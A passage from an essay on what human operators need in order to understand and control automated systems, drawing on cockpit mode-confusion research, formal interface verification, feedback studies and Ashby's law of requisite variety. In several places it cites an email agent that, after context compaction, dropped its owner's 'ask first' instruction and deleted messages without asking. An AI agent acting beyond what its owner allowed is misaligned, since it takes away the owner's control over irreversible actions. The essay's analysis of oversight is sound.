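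Even a computer would have difficulty, because differentiation amplifies noise. If the robot's position reading wobbles by a millimetre in each direction five times a second, a velocity calculated directly from it will be wrong by up to 3 centimetres per second, which may be tolerable. The acceleration will be wrong by up to 1 metre per second squared, which could easily be more than the robot's true acceleration, even though both quantities are fully recoverable under the rank test.

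The test also doesn't measure how a display presents its information, so the 15 meters for tying shoes would score well. Real operators learn a system's dynamics from training, which may not cover a situation they later have to handle. The simulator used to train the Three Mile Island operators could not reproduce the conditions they faced in the accident.

The objection is a good reason not to treat a passing result as proof that people will understand a display. A failing result is much more conclusive, because if a perfect calculator could not recover a quantity from the display, a person cannot either, regardless of their experience or how attractive the layout is. The exception is someone with other information, such as an operator who knows that the robot started from rest. Designers can therefore use the test to reject displays before building them, then study the remaining ones with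 real users.

A computer can also estimate the system's state and show it to the operator. In *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, Gopinath (2026) recalls test pilots who disliked an autopilot that had disconnected the joystick from the aircraft's control surfaces. It was precise, but the pilots could no longer feel what the aircraft was doing. Gopinath proposed keeping the autopilot in control while a computer moved the joystick according to its estimate of the aircraft's state, with a switch for the pilot to take over.

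Engineers call a program that makes such an estimate an observer. It runs a model of the system alongside the real one and keeps correcting it:

d*x̂*/d*t* = *Ax̂* + *Bu* + *K*(*y* − *Cx̂*).

Here *x̂* is the estimated state, *Cx̂* is what the readings should be if the estimate is right, and *K* sets how strongly the program responds to a discrepancy. In the ideal linear case, if the state is observable, the designer can choose *K* to make the estimation error shrink as fast as desired. In practice, as Gopinath notes, noise, errors in the model and the limits of numerical calculation restrict how accurate the estimate can be.

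An observer's estimates also depend on the assumptions in its model. If the model had assumed that the relief valve always moved as commanded, the observer would have shown it as closed, just as the light did. But the discrepancy *y* − *Cx̂* would probably have grown, because the pressure kept falling and nothing in the model accounted for the fall. A display that included this discrepancy could have warned the operators that something was wrong with the model, even if it could not identify the error.

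Gopinath asks whether enough of an AI system's state can be estimated, with adequate bounds on the uncertainty, to support the interventions that may be required. At Three Mile Island, the operators could stop the leak simply by closing a second valve, which blocked the line to the stuck one. They closed it at 6:22 that morning, and one of them later testified that they did so because they could think of nothing else to do.

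## Defined transitions, or predicting what happens next

The operators at Three Mile Island were more or less guessing when they closed the second valve. An operator usually needs to know what a command will do before giving it, and what the system may do without one. Both depend on the rules for the system's transitions.

### State machines and modes

Engineers often write such rules as a finite state machine. It consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of events, a starting state and a rule *f* that gives the next state:

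next state = *f*(present state, event).

The machine is deterministic if *f* always gives exactly one next state. A much simplified state machine for an email agent like Summer Yue's might look like this:

| Present state | Agent finds an old message | Compaction occurs | Owner ends the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking first | Proposes to delete it, stays in "asking first" | Moves to "acting" | Moves to "stopped" |
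| Acting | Deletes it, stays in "acting" | Stays in "acting" | Moves to "stopped" |
| Stopped | Cannot happen | Cannot happen | Stays in "stopped" |

An old message leads to a question in the first row and a deletion in the second. "Asking first" and "acting" are therefore two modes, settings under which the same event has different effects. An owner who does not account for compaction will predict the agent correctly until compaction occurs and wrongly afterward. Real agents are less predictable, because compaction does not always lose an instruction and a language model can choose different actions in the same state.

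Mode confusion arises when the system is in one mode and the operator's model is in another, and the operator may not notice at once. *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004) gives a small example in which a machine and its user's model diverge at the second input but produce the same outputs until the fourth. By then the user may not know which earlier step caused the mismatch.

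State machines soon become too large to draw. Ten switches with two positions each have 1,024 combinations, and an ordinary diagram needs a separate state for every one. David Harel, an Israeli computer scientist, introduced a notation called statecharts in the 1980s to keep such diagrams readable. In a statechart, states can contain other states, so a single arrow from "autopilot on" to "autopilot off" replaces a separate arrow from each mode inside "autopilot on". Statecharts also show parts that operate at the same time side by side, so the ten switches need only 20 states. A reader can study one part or one level at a time, although the behaviour is no simpler and an event in one part can still cause a transition in another.

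### Surprises in the cockpit

Much of the research on modes is about airliners. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied how pilots work with the flight management system, which can fly an aircraft automatically from just after takeoff through landing. The system offered at least five ways to change altitude. Early computerised devices such as word processors changed mode only when the user did something. A flight management system also changes mode by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or when the pilot's settings would make it fly too slowly. Pilots therefore need what Sarter and Woods call mode awareness, the ability to track and anticipate the automation's behaviour.

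A questionnaire went to 887 pilots of the Boeing 737-300, and 135 replied. About two-thirds of those who replied agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Pilots with a grievance may have been more likely to reply, but the details they gave are still informative. Twenty-eight reports described mode changes that the pilot had not commanded. Most concerned the vertical speed mode, in which the aircraft climbs or descends at a rate the pilot has chosen. If that rate pushes the airspeed too far from its target, the system switches to another mode, and the rate can change dramatically without any action by the crew.

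Sarter and Woods then watched 20 pilots fly an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a simulator. Fourteen had an average of about 1,000 hours of experience with this kind of cockpit, and the other six were finishing their training for it. Just before takeoff, the researchers asked each pilot how they would abort the takeoff at 40 knots.

The correct answer depends on the mode of the automatic throttle system. Until the aircraft reaches 64 knots, the system pushes the throttles to takeoff thrust. If a pilot pulls them back, they advance again unless the pilot also disconnects the system. From 64 knots on, the throttles stay where the pilot puts them. Sixteen of the 20 pilots described a procedure that left out disconnecting the system. The other four included it straight away, but one of them was following what he took to be standard procedure and did not know the reason for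 it. Three pilots could describe the modes correctly in the debriefing but had not applied that knowledge when describing the procedure.

Most of these pilots handled routine tasks well, so ordinary flights would have given them few chances to discover the gap, as some said afterwards. The sample was small, and answering a question in a simulator differs from aborting a takeoff. But a pilot who had time to think and still could not describe the right action would probably not do better on a runway.

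Mode confusion can be fatal. In 1992 an Airbus A320 was approaching Strasbourg at night, in poor weather, after a late change of course. As Bredereke and Lankenau describe it, the crew wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, or about 1,000 feet per minute. But the autopilot was in vertical speed mode, where "3.3" on the display meant 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft hit the ground, and 87 people died. The number on the display was accurate, but it could mean either an angle or a speed, and the crew had to check a separate indication to find out which.

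Other mode changes are accidental. Flight Safety Foundation (2008) quotes a DC-9 captain whose first officer was cleaning the controls with a wet wipe at 34,000 feet when he knocked the autopilot out of altitude-hold mode and into climb mode.

### Running the machine and the operator's model together

*Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (Degani and Heymann, 2002) sets out a way to look for mismatches systematically. Asaf Degani was a researcher at NASA and Michael Heymann a computer scientist at the Technion in Israel. Their method needs four descriptions:

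- The machine, as a deterministic state machine.
- The task, which sorts the machine's states into classes that the operator must tell apart, such as legal and illegal.
- The operator's model, as a second and usually smaller state machine, with each of its states assigned to one of the same classes.
- The display, as a list of which events the operator can perceive. It may show an event as it is, merge several events so that they look the same, or hide an event completely.

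In *Pilot-Autopilot Interaction*, Degani and Heymann imagine a machine that takes one of two routes to its goal when the operator presses a button. One route might deploy an aircraft's thrust reversers in flight. The operator has to know which condition selects the route, and the display has to show whether that condition holds. A second condition affects only which harmless states the machine passes through later, so the operator's model for this task can omit it.

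Once the four descriptions exist, an analyst runs the two state machines in step. Suppose the machine is in state *q* and the operator's model is in state *p*. An event moves the machine to *q*′. If the operator can perceive the event, the model moves to *p*′ in response to what the display shows; otherwise it stays at *p*. The analyst begins with the starting pair and follows every possible event from each pair reached. With *m* machine states and *k* states in the operator's model, there are at most *mk* pairs, so the search must end.

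It can reveal two main kinds of fault. In an error state, the machine and the operator's model are in different classes, so the operator believes that an illegal state is legal or that a legal state is illegal. The second mistake could lead an operator to shut down a system that was working properly. In a blocking state, something can happen in the machine that the operator's model excludes. The operator then sees an event they cannot explain, and cannot tell from the model what state the machine is in.

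Degani and Heymann's worked example consists of an abstract machine and an operator's model of it. The machine has five states, 1 to 5, and the model has three, A, B and C. The events are α, β, γ, δ and μ, and the display does not show μ. The machine starts in state 1 and the model in state A (the pair 1A). Of the 15 pairs of machine and model states, 11 can occur.

One sequence shows how the two drift apart. Each δ moves the machine one step around a loop of three states, while the operator's model merely switches between A and B:

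| Events so far | Machine | Operator's model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | A |
| δ | Second state in the loop | B |
| δ, δ | Third state in the loop | A |
| δ, δ, δ | 1 | B |

The machine has returned to its starting state, but the operator's model has not. If α happens next, the machine enters an illegal state that the operator does not detect, because their model indicates a legal one. This happens even though the operator has perceived every event in the sequence and followed their model correctly. The search also finds a blocking state, where β can occur in the machine but the operator's model has no transition for it.

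Degani and Heymann present a different operator's model, also with three states, that follows the same five-state machine without any error or blocking state. The first model failed because it had the wrong states and transitions, not because it was too small. A training department could therefore teach the second model without changing the machine or giving the operator more to remember. Degani and Heymann have also developed an algorithm that generates suitable models and displays.

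### The missing altitude

Degani and Heymann had no such model available for their main case, part of the autopilot of a widely used airliner. They worked out its behaviour through extensive tests on a flight simulator and took the pilots' model from the aircraft manual.

To climb, a pilot sets a target altitude in a window on the control panel and engages a climb mode such as vertical speed. If the target is above the aircraft, the aircraft will level off there, but if the target is below, the aircraft will climb at the chosen rate without limit. As the aircraft approaches a target above it, the autopilot automatically switches to capture mode, which guides it along a smooth curve into level flight. The switching point depends on the climb rate, altitude and acceleration, so the pilot does not know it in advance.

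Air traffic controllers sometimes change their instructions at this point, and the pilot then has to reset the target during the capture. Rushby (2001), in *Analyzing Cockpit Interfaces Using Formal Methods*, compares four possible settings. The aircraft is climbing to 27,000 feet, capture mode began at 25,000 feet, and the pilot turns the dial as the aircraft passes 26,000 feet:

| New target (feet) | What the aircraft does |
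|---|---|
| 27,500 | Climbs and levels off at 27,500 |
| 26,500 | Climbs and levels off at 26,500 |
| 25,500 | Descends and levels off at 25,500 |
| 24,500 | Climbs without limit |

The last two settings are both below the aircraft, and in both cases the pilot wants to descend. The autopilot treats them differently because it compares the new target with the altitude at which the capture began, rather than with the aircraft's current altitude. A climbing aircraft will level off at the new target if that target is at or above the altitude where the capture began, and will climb without limit if it is below.

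A pilot could reasonably hold either of two simpler models. The first is that the aircraft always goes to the altitude in the window, as it does in most cases pilots see. The second is that any target behind the aircraft leads to an unlimited climb, because the training manual indicates that resetting the target returns the autopilot to vertical speed mode, and this is the usual rule for that mode.

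Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, tested both with Murφ, a program that explores every state a system can reach. He reduced altitude to eleven levels and set Murφ to report any case in which the pilot's model and the autopilot differed on whether the climb had a limit. It explored a few hundred states in a fraction of a second and found a mismatch with each model. The first model fails for targets below *s*, where the pilot expects the aircraft to level off but it keeps climbing. The second fails for targets between *s* and the current altitude, where the pilot expects an unlimited climb but the aircraft descends.

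No compromise between them can work, because the display doesn't show *s*. Suppose two aircraft are passing 26,000 feet in capture mode, both with a new target of 25,500. If one began its capture at 25,000 feet and the other at 25,800, the first will descend and the second will climb without limit. Both pilots see the same altitude, target and mode, so no rule based on those readings can correctly predict what both aircraft will do.

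Although a pilot could in principle obtain *s* from the display, Degani and Heymann conclude that a pilot cannot do so reliably, and this seems right. The pilot would have to notice the word "Capture" appear, without being able to predict when, and read the altitude at that instant from a moving scale before the number rolled past. The display does not keep the value afterwards.

An airline crew encountered the fault in 1989 and reported it to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. They had just passed 26,500 feet on a climb to 27,000 when controllers at Memphis Center told them to descend to 24,000. The autopilot had already entered capture mode. The first officer set 24,000 in the window, which was below the altitude where the capture had begun, and the aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet per minute. No warning sounded, and the climb was too gentle for either pilot to notice. At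 that rate, the climb from 26,500 to 28,500 feet would have taken nearly seven minutes. When Memphis Center asked for their altitude at 28,500 feet, the aircraft was 4,500 feet above its assigned altitude, in airspace where the controllers might have placed another aircraft. The captain replied and immediately started down.

### Training, display or machine

Neither the pilots' manuals nor their courses mentioned the rule. If the training had included it, pilots would have known that the outcome was uncertain and might have watched the altitude more closely. But they still could not have predicted what the aircraft was about to do, because they would not have known *s*, which they needed to apply the rule.

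Degani and Heymann see two ways to repair the display. It could show *s*, but pilots would then have to compare numbers in their heads at a busy moment. It could also just indicate whether the aircraft will level off, which seems better because the task depends only on that. The remaining option is to change the autopilot. The crew in the incident recommended that the computer prevent the aircraft from climbing above the last altitude the controllers had assigned. Rushby also considers the design flawed. He thinks a fairly simple model should be enough to predict the effects of an operator's actions, even if the system's internal logic is complicated.

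The Airbus A320 that crashed at Bangalore in 1990 had a similar trap. Selecting a lower altitude could have a different effect once the aircraft was close to its target. According to Sarter and Woods, the pilot probably did not realise that the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude he had set earlier. Selecting a lower one therefore put the autopilot into open descent, a mode in which the engines idled and the system ignored altitude limits programmed earlier. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact, too late to recover.

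*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) examines a third case, from a NASA simulator study with 22 crews. An MD-88 was climbing to 5,000 feet when its autopilot entered capture mode. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the vertical speed, which cancelled the capture and left no limit on the climb. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet after he intervened. Even with an excellent display, he could hardly have reacted to the new mode in a tenth of a second. An autopilot that kept the altitude limit whenever the pilot adjusted the vertical speed would have done what he expected.

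Bredereke and Lankenau describe Rolland, a robotic wheelchair from the University of Bremen whose designers took that approach. Rolland switches by itself into a mode that steers around obstacles, and its user may not notice. Because the wheelchair turns during a detour, a user who kept the joystick pointing forward would have ended up heading in the wrong direction. The designers therefore made Rolland return to its original heading once it had passed the obstacle. A user who assumes that pushing forward means carrying on in the same direction can then predict where the wheelchair will head, even without knowing that the mode exists.

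### How far the method reaches

Designers usually look for such faults by having test pilots fly a simulator. Rushby points out that pilots can try only a small fraction of the possible combinations of events, whereas a program can examine all of them in a simplified model. Based on experience with computer hardware and communication protocols, he thinks the complete search of a simplified model generally finds more problems. He recommends using such searches alongside tests with people, who may behave in ways that nobody thought to put in the model.

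Simplification works best when the system moves in distinct steps. Rushby's eleven altitude levels were enough to expose the capture fault because the fault depended only on which of two altitudes was higher. They could not have shown whether an aircraft had enough height and speed left to recover from a mistake. Oishi and other engineers have extended interface checking to continuous motion by calculating the conditions under which a system can always remain safe.

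Degani and Heymann also assume that the machine is deterministic, but Bredereke and Lankenau relax this assumption. They count a mismatch as a surprise only if the system does something that the operator's model rules out, or fails to do something that the model requires. Someone who dials a telephone number expects either a ringing tone or a busy tone, so neither is a surprise. If the telephone itself began to ring, the caller's model would be wrong. The same approach could allow for an AI agent that may take any of several actions, as long as its operator knows that each is possible.

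However, an operator's model can easily become correct but useless in this way. A model in which the agent "may delete something or may not" will never be wrong, but it doesn't help the owner decide whether to leave the agent alone. Bredereke and Lankenau warn that people can quickly become unable to keep track of several possible futures. They advise designers to make systems as deterministic as possible and to have the machine give a visible signal whenever it makes a choice of its own.

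The method also assumes that operators perceive every event the display shows, but people miss things in plain view. During the final approach in Sarter and Woods's simulator, the radio signal that guides an aircraft to the runway failed, and its markings disappeared from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at that display. An analyst can allow for such lapses by marking an event as hidden, but must know beforehand which events people are likely to miss.

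The most serious difficulty is obtaining the operator's model, which an analyst has to write down as a state machine but cannot read directly from the operator's mind. Bredereke and Lankenau call extracting it from an individual notoriously difficult and expensive. People learn and forget, and while working they use only the knowledge that seems relevant, so the model an analyst records in an interview may differ from the one the same pilot uses days later. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, also find people considerably harder to model than machines, which engineers have designed and can describe.

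Operators also differ from one another. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five events in which automation had behaved unexpectedly. The share who gave a complete and correct explanation ranged from 19% for one event to 86% for another. A single written model could not represent all of these pilots, least of all for the event that most could not fully explain.

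A system that passes the check is therefore free of surprises only for operators who hold the model the analyst wrote down and notice what the display shows. Rushby accepts this because he uses the method to find faults, not to prove that there are none. A plausible model is enough for that purpose, and he suggests taking one from training materials or human factors specialists. If a plausible model leads to a surprise, some real operator may well hold it. The capture fault is stronger evidence, because any model based on the altitude, target and mode shown to the pilot would fail. Degani and Heymann did not need to know what the Memphis crew were thinking to show that no one could have predicted from the display where the aircraft would go.

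## Causal feedback, or learning from one's own actions

Operators learn much of a system's behaviour by using it, partly because manuals leave things out, as the autopilot's manual left out the rule about captures. They give a command, see what happens and adjust their model of the system. This works only if they get causal feedback, which has to meet three conditions:

- It is visible: the display shows what the action changed.
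- It is timely: the effect appears while the operator still remembers the action and can still do something about it.
- It is separable: the operator can tell the effect apart from changes that had other causes.

The feedback from Norman's refrigerator came a day late, and an owner who had moved both controls could not tell what effect each had had.

### Acting and watching

Suppose a thermostat keeps a room at 20 °C all winter. The heater runs often on cold days and rarely on mild ones, while the room's temperature stays the same. Someone who only watched the heater and the thermometer would find no relationship between them and might conclude that the heater has no effect. If they switched it off on a cold day, they would soon see the room get colder.

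The philosopher James Woodward explains the difference in *Making Things Happen* (2003). On his interventionist account, *X* causes *Y* if some intervention on *X* would change *Y*. An intervention overrides whatever normally controls *X*, affects *Y* only through *X*, and is unrelated to the other causes of *Y*. Switching the heater off by hand can meet these requirements. The thermostat's adjustments do not, because they depend on the weather, which also affects the room.

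Like the thermostat, operators take many of their actions in response to the system's state. They add cooling because a plant is getting hot, so if the temperature keeps rising, they cannot easily tell whether the cooling failed or prevented a faster rise. To learn what a control does, they may have to move it when the plant doesn't need it, leave everything else alone and wait. Experimenters achieve something similar by assigning people to treatments at random. Funke (1995) explains in *Experimental Research on Complex Problem Solving* that this lets them attribute a difference in results to the treatment. Some researchers object that in a system with feedback loops, such as predators and their prey, calling one part the cause and another the effect is artificial. Funke replies that loops also consist of causes and effects. An ecologist could test how foxes affect rabbits by removing the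 foxes from an island and counting the rabbits a year later.

### The beer game

In the beer distribution game, a management exercise from MIT, an operator's actions take weeks to have an effect. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they fill the orders they receive and order more beer from the next player up the chain (the factory brews its own). Each case in stock costs a player $0.50 a week, and each case owed but not delivered costs $1.00. The players may not confer. Customers buy four cases a week until week 5 and eight from then on, but only the retailer sees this.

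*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) analyses the 11 games with reliable bookkeeping from a set of 48, whose 192 players included students and senior executives. Customer demand changed only once, yet orders swung widely in every game, with larger swings further up the supply chain. Factory orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week. Players ran out of beer, their backlog peaked at an average of 35 cases, and about five weeks later they had an average of 40 cases in stock.

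The average team's costs were ten times those of a simulated team that used a simple ordering rule. Sterman had tuned that rule to this particular game, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much a sensible player could have saved. He then fitted the same kind of rule to each player's orders:

order = *D* + α(*S*′ − *S* − β*L*), or zero if this is negative.

Here *D* is the demand the player expects, *S* is the stock in hand, *S*′ is the player's target, and *L* is the supply line, the beer ordered but not yet received. The player orders a fraction α of any shortfall each week and takes a fraction β of the supply line into account. The best value for each fraction was 1. The players' average β was 0.34, and only five of the 44 counted more than two-thirds of the supply line. Sterman compares ignoring the supply line to ordering another dinner each time the waiter passes because you are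 still hungry and the first has not arrived.

The factory manager on a team called Grizzly ignored the supply line (β = 0). When the distributor's orders rose to 20 cases a week, this player ordered about two-thirds of the same shortfall (α = 0.65) three weeks in a row. The factory's orders peaked at 50 cases, and it later had 69 in stock and few orders to fill. On another team, Suds, the factory manager faced a larger surge, to 50 cases a week, but counted the whole supply line. That player cut orders before the backlog peaked, and the factory's orders varied less than the distributor's.

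Players could see part of the supply line as pennies on the board, and they could have worked out the total by subtracting what had arrived from what they had ordered. But this took arithmetic, whereas they could see their stock in hand directly.

After the game, Sterman asked players to sketch what they thought customers had ordered. Most drew a wave that rose to between 12 and 40 cases a week and then collapsed, and some refused to believe the true pattern. The guess was reasonable for a factory manager, whose incoming orders had surged and collapsed. Those orders combined customer demand with the reactions of three other players, including reactions to the factory's own late deliveries. Players could see their results but could not tell how much they had contributed to them. Few suggested that their own decisions had caused the trouble, and many thought better demand forecasts would have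 helped. Sterman points out that even a perfect forecast would not stop a player who ignores the supply line from ordering too much.

Existing beliefs can also prevent people from learning. *Basic Topics and Approaches to the Study of Complex Problem Solving* (Buchner, 1995) describes an experiment in which participants controlled one of two simulations that ran on the same equations. One was an abstract machine with three dials and three gauges. The other was a cherry tree whose inputs were water, light and warmth, and whose outputs were cherries, leaves and insects. Participants learned how the machine worked but nothing about the tree, presumably because they held on to what they thought they knew about trees.

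Sterman suspected that experience alone might not make people better at the beer game. Fu and Gonzalez tested this in two experiments and found that repeated practice significantly improved performance. Sterman's results came from single games, so they are weak evidence of how the same people would have played after practice.

### Fighting simulated fires

"Delay" covers several problems that look alike to an operator, who gives a command and for a while sees no result. Brehmer and Elg, in *Heuristics in dynamic decision making*, distinguish three:

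- dead time, before the system starts to respond;
- time constants, the time the response needs to take effect;
- information delay, before the operator learns about the effect.

Slow action and late reports call for different responses. A fire chief whose crews travel slowly should send more of them, because the fire will have grown by the time they arrive. If the crews are quick but their reports are late, sending more may be a waste, because the fire may already be out.

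Berndt Brehmer, a Swedish psychologist, studied these delays with a simulated forest fire. Participants watched the fire spread with the wind on a map and directed a small number of fire-fighting units. They quickly learned to cope with travel time by sending many units at once, but they had considerable trouble with dead time and late reports. Brehmer and Nählinder, in *Achieving what cannot be done*, suggest that this is because people can watch the units travel but have to infer the other delays.

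They then examined whether participants had learned how long things took or had only learned to send a lot of units. Ten students fought 28 fires with eight units. Some fires started close to the base and needed one unit, and others started far away and needed four. The students sent an average of 3.2 units to the close fires and 4.2 to the distant ones. They also made the problem easier by moving nearly all their units away from the base in the 40 seconds before each fire broke out. In a second experiment, with 40 students, the researchers did not allow them to move units in advance. Performance got worse, and the students no longer distinguished between fires that needed different numbers of units.

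Brehmer and Elg gave 46 students much better feedback. Each student practised on 60 fires, some needing one unit and others two. The program judged every decision immediately, and after a mistake it made the student watch the correct solution play out. The students still did not learn to tell the two kinds of fire apart, and they tended to send more units than necessary. Meeting the three conditions therefore does not guarantee that people will learn, because this feedback was visible, timely and about one decision at a time.

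The students' approach, which Brehmer and Elg call "better safe than sorry", puts fires out but uses some extra resources. Many American cities also position crews in advance, placing their fire stations so that crews can reach any house within a set number of minutes. Designers can likewise sometimes shorten a delay instead of expecting operators to predict its consequences.

Some evidence suggests that delay matters less than whether people can separate the effects of their own actions from other changes. In *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*, Diehl (1989) asked people to keep a stock at its target when their own actions also altered the disturbance they were trying to correct. Performance got worse as this side effect became stronger, but Diehl could not show that the length of its delay made a difference. *Learning in Dynamic Simulation Games* (Bakken, 1989) reports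 that the best players in the fire-fighting studies planned for where the fire would be instead of reacting to where it was.

### The sugar factory

People may also learn to control a system without being able to say how it works. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, had participants run a simulated sugar factory. On each turn they chose the number of workers, and their goal was to keep output at 9,000 tons. The factory followed the rule

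*P*<sub>new</sub> = 2*W* − *P*<sub>old</sub>,

where *W* is the number of workers in hundreds and *P* is the output in thousands of tons, both from 1 to 12. On about two-thirds of turns, the program also moved the result up or down by one. Apart from these random changes, a factory with 900 workers that starts at 6,000 tons will produce 12,000 on the next turn, then 6,000, then 12,000 again. This is baffling for anyone who expects the same workforce to produce the same amount of sugar.

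Practice made participants better at controlling the factory but no better at answering questions about it. Verbal instruction improved their answers but not their control. Participants who controlled the factory well tended to answer slightly worse. Some psychologists took these results as evidence for two separate kinds of learning, one conscious and one not, that could interfere with each other.

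*Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge* (Buchner, Funke and Berry, 1995) offers a simpler explanation. To answer the questions, people had to predict the factory's next output from a given output and workforce, which can combine in 144 ways. People who keep the factory near its target see only a few of these combinations, while people who control it badly see more and can therefore answer more questions. In an experiment with 38 students, those who had seen more combinations in the second block of 30 turns spent less time on target (a correlation of −0.40) and answered more questions correctly (0.37).

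A second experiment, with 81 students, complicated this account. Students who had to reach a new target in each block of turns saw more combinations than those with a constant target (39.5 on average against 31.1), but answered fewer questions correctly (8.2 out of 24 against 9.7). Seeing more combinations does not by itself teach people much, perhaps because they need to see a combination more than once to remember it.

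Still, an operator who succeeds sees less of how the system behaves under other conditions. Pilots on routine flights have this problem, as did Summer Yue with her small test inbox.

The sugar factory is a good counterexample to the claim that people must be able to describe a system to control it, and Dienes and Berry (1997) review similar evidence. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that control requires understanding in the operator's sense, because people can predict a system and choose the right command without putting the rules into words. Participants' control was also modest. In the first experiment by Buchner and colleagues, they were on target in about 9 of the last 30 turns, even though 8,000 and 10,000 tons also counted as on target. Someone who knew the equation could expect to be on target in about 25, despite the random changes.

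Berry later concluded that what people learn from such a task is probably partly conscious and partly unconscious. What they learn also depends on their goal. In experiments by Geddes (1997) with another of Berry and Broadbent's tasks, people who looked for a pattern learned explicit rules, while people who only tried to control the system remembered particular instances. Remembered instances help most in situations like the ones that produced them, so this kind of skill may fail an operator when something unusual happens. It is also hard to share, and Banks points out that knowledge people cannot put into words may serve an individual well but hinder a group that has to discuss what to do, as operators must when they hand over a shift.

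### Asking why

An operator who sees a surprising result may have to guess its cause. Programmers face this problem when they debug, because the code that causes an error can be far from where the error appears. Amy Ko and Brad Myers, then at Carnegie Mellon University, built a debugger called the Whyline that lets programmers ask about the result directly.

The first version of the Whyline worked with Alice, a system for teaching programming through 3D animation. In one example, a game character called Pac should shrink when a ghost catches it, but it doesn't. The programmer opens a menu and chooses a question that amounts to "Why didn't Pac shrink?" The Whyline then works backward through a record of what the program did. It might show that the instruction to shrink depended on a condition, and which earlier events made that condition false. With an ordinary debugger, the programmer has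 to guess which part of the code to inspect, and a wrong guess can waste a lot of time.

In *Designing the Whyline* (2004), Ko and Myers compared how people debugged the same problems with and without the tool. The Whyline cut debugging time by a factor of nearly eight and helped people complete 40% more tasks. Few people took part, and the programs were small. Ko and Myers later built a version for Java, a language that professionals use, and tested it on two real bugs in a large open-source program. Programmers with the Whyline succeeded about three times as often as those with a conventional debugger, and were about twice as fast.

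"Why didn't" questions are especially useful because an ordinary log lists only what happened. A tool needs the program's rules as well as its history to answer them, because it must work out what would need to have been different for the missing event to happen. Some software makes these questions easier to answer by storing provenance, a record of which earlier event and which rule caused each action.

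### Undo and trial runs

Experiments on a running system can cause problems, so people often avoid ones they would learn from. Undo reduces this risk by letting a person who is unsure what a command does try it, look at the result and reverse it.

Undo also makes effects easier to separate, because the operator can try several commands from the same starting point. In the sugar factory, every turn changes the output and therefore what the next command will do. If participants could have returned to 6,000 tons after each attempt, they would have found that, apart from the random changes, 700 workers produce 8,000 tons, 800 produce 10,000 and 900 produce 12,000. They could then have seen fairly easily that each extra hundred workers adds 2,000 tons.

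Operators can safely learn by trying actions and undoing them only if undo reverses everything that matters. An email agent can restore a message from the trash, but it can't take back a reply that someone has already read. If the undo button looks the same in both cases, it may encourage an operator to try something that can't be reversed.

An operator can test an irreversible action with a trial run. Some programs have a "dry run" setting that lists the files a command would delete without deleting them. Operators can also try a command on a copy of the system or in a simulator. A simulator can run faster than the real system, which helps most when the process is slow. Brehmer (1989), in *Feedback Delays and Control in Complex Dynamic Systems*, notes that the effects of some actions in industrial plants may not be apparent for hours.

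Operators who test a system on a copy can only learn about behaviour that the copy reproduces. A full-sized copy of Yue's real inbox would have been a better test than her small test inbox, and she would have lost nothing if the agent had emptied it.

### When quick feedback misleads

Fast, clear feedback can still mislead an operator if an action's early effects differ from its later ones. Suppose a web service has a fault that gradually uses up its memory. Each time the service slows down, an operator restarts it, and it is fast again within a minute. After ten restarts, the operator has strong evidence that restarting works but still knows nothing about the fault. Faster feedback could make this worse. Sterman found that his players tended to blame causes that seemed close in time and space to the trouble, and people who do this will give too much weight to whatever happens first.

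Designers can display early signs of the slow effect. A chart of memory use would show the operator that the problem starts building again after every restart. In the beer game, a running total of beer ordered but not yet delivered would let players see a consequence of their orders that is still several weeks away.

Another approach is to give operators more than the results of their actions. *Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments* reports an experiment in which people managed simulated software projects. Earlier studies had found that feedback about outcomes did not improve performance in such tasks. People given cognitive feedback, which explains how the quantities in a task relate to one another, did best. Those given feedforward, or guidance in advance, came second. Simulators can also help, since a person can see the long-run effects of a decision many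 times in an afternoon.

These replies answer the objection only if designers already know about the slow effect they need to chart, explain or simulate. They may not know about it in a new system such as an AI agent, whose early mistakes can surface many steps later. In that case, an operator can try a change in one small part of the system and wait for slow effects to appear before extending the change to the rest.

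## Whether the four properties are enough

An operator who can name a system's parts, work out its state, predict its changes and trace their causes seems to have everything they need to control it. The argument for this has three steps:

1. To control a system for some task, an operator needs a model of it that is adequate for that task.
2. An operator can form such a model only if the system has units they can name, state they can recover, changes they can predict and effects they can trace.
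3. Therefore, an operator can control any system that has all four properties.

The first two steps imply only that the four properties are necessary for control, so the third step, that they are sufficient, does not follow. It also requires two converse claims: that the four properties always let an operator form an adequate model, and that anyone with an adequate model can control the system.

### Enough responses

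The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby found a limit on control that does not involve models at all. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he describes a game for two players. One picks a row of a table, which stands for a disturbance. The other sees the choice and picks a column, which stands for a response, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. Suppose there are eight disturbances and two responses, and the second player wants as few different outcomes as possible:

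| Disturbance | Response X | Response Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | e |
| 2 | e | a |
| 3 | b | f |
| 4 | f | b |
| 5 | c | g |
| 6 | g | c |
| 7 | d | h |
| 8 | h | d |

Answering the odd rows with X and the even rows with Y leaves four outcomes, a to d. No strategy can do better. Each outcome appears only once in a column, so it can occur for at most one disturbance through X and one through Y. Covering eight disturbances therefore takes at least 8/2 = 4 outcomes. With *r* disturbances and *c* responses, the minimum is *r*/*c*. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety and usually wrote it with logarithms:

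*V*<sub>O</sub> ≥ *V*<sub>D</sub> − *V*<sub>R</sub>,

where the three terms are the logarithms of the numbers of outcomes, disturbances and responses. To hold a plant to a single outcome against eight disturbances, an operator would need eight responses.

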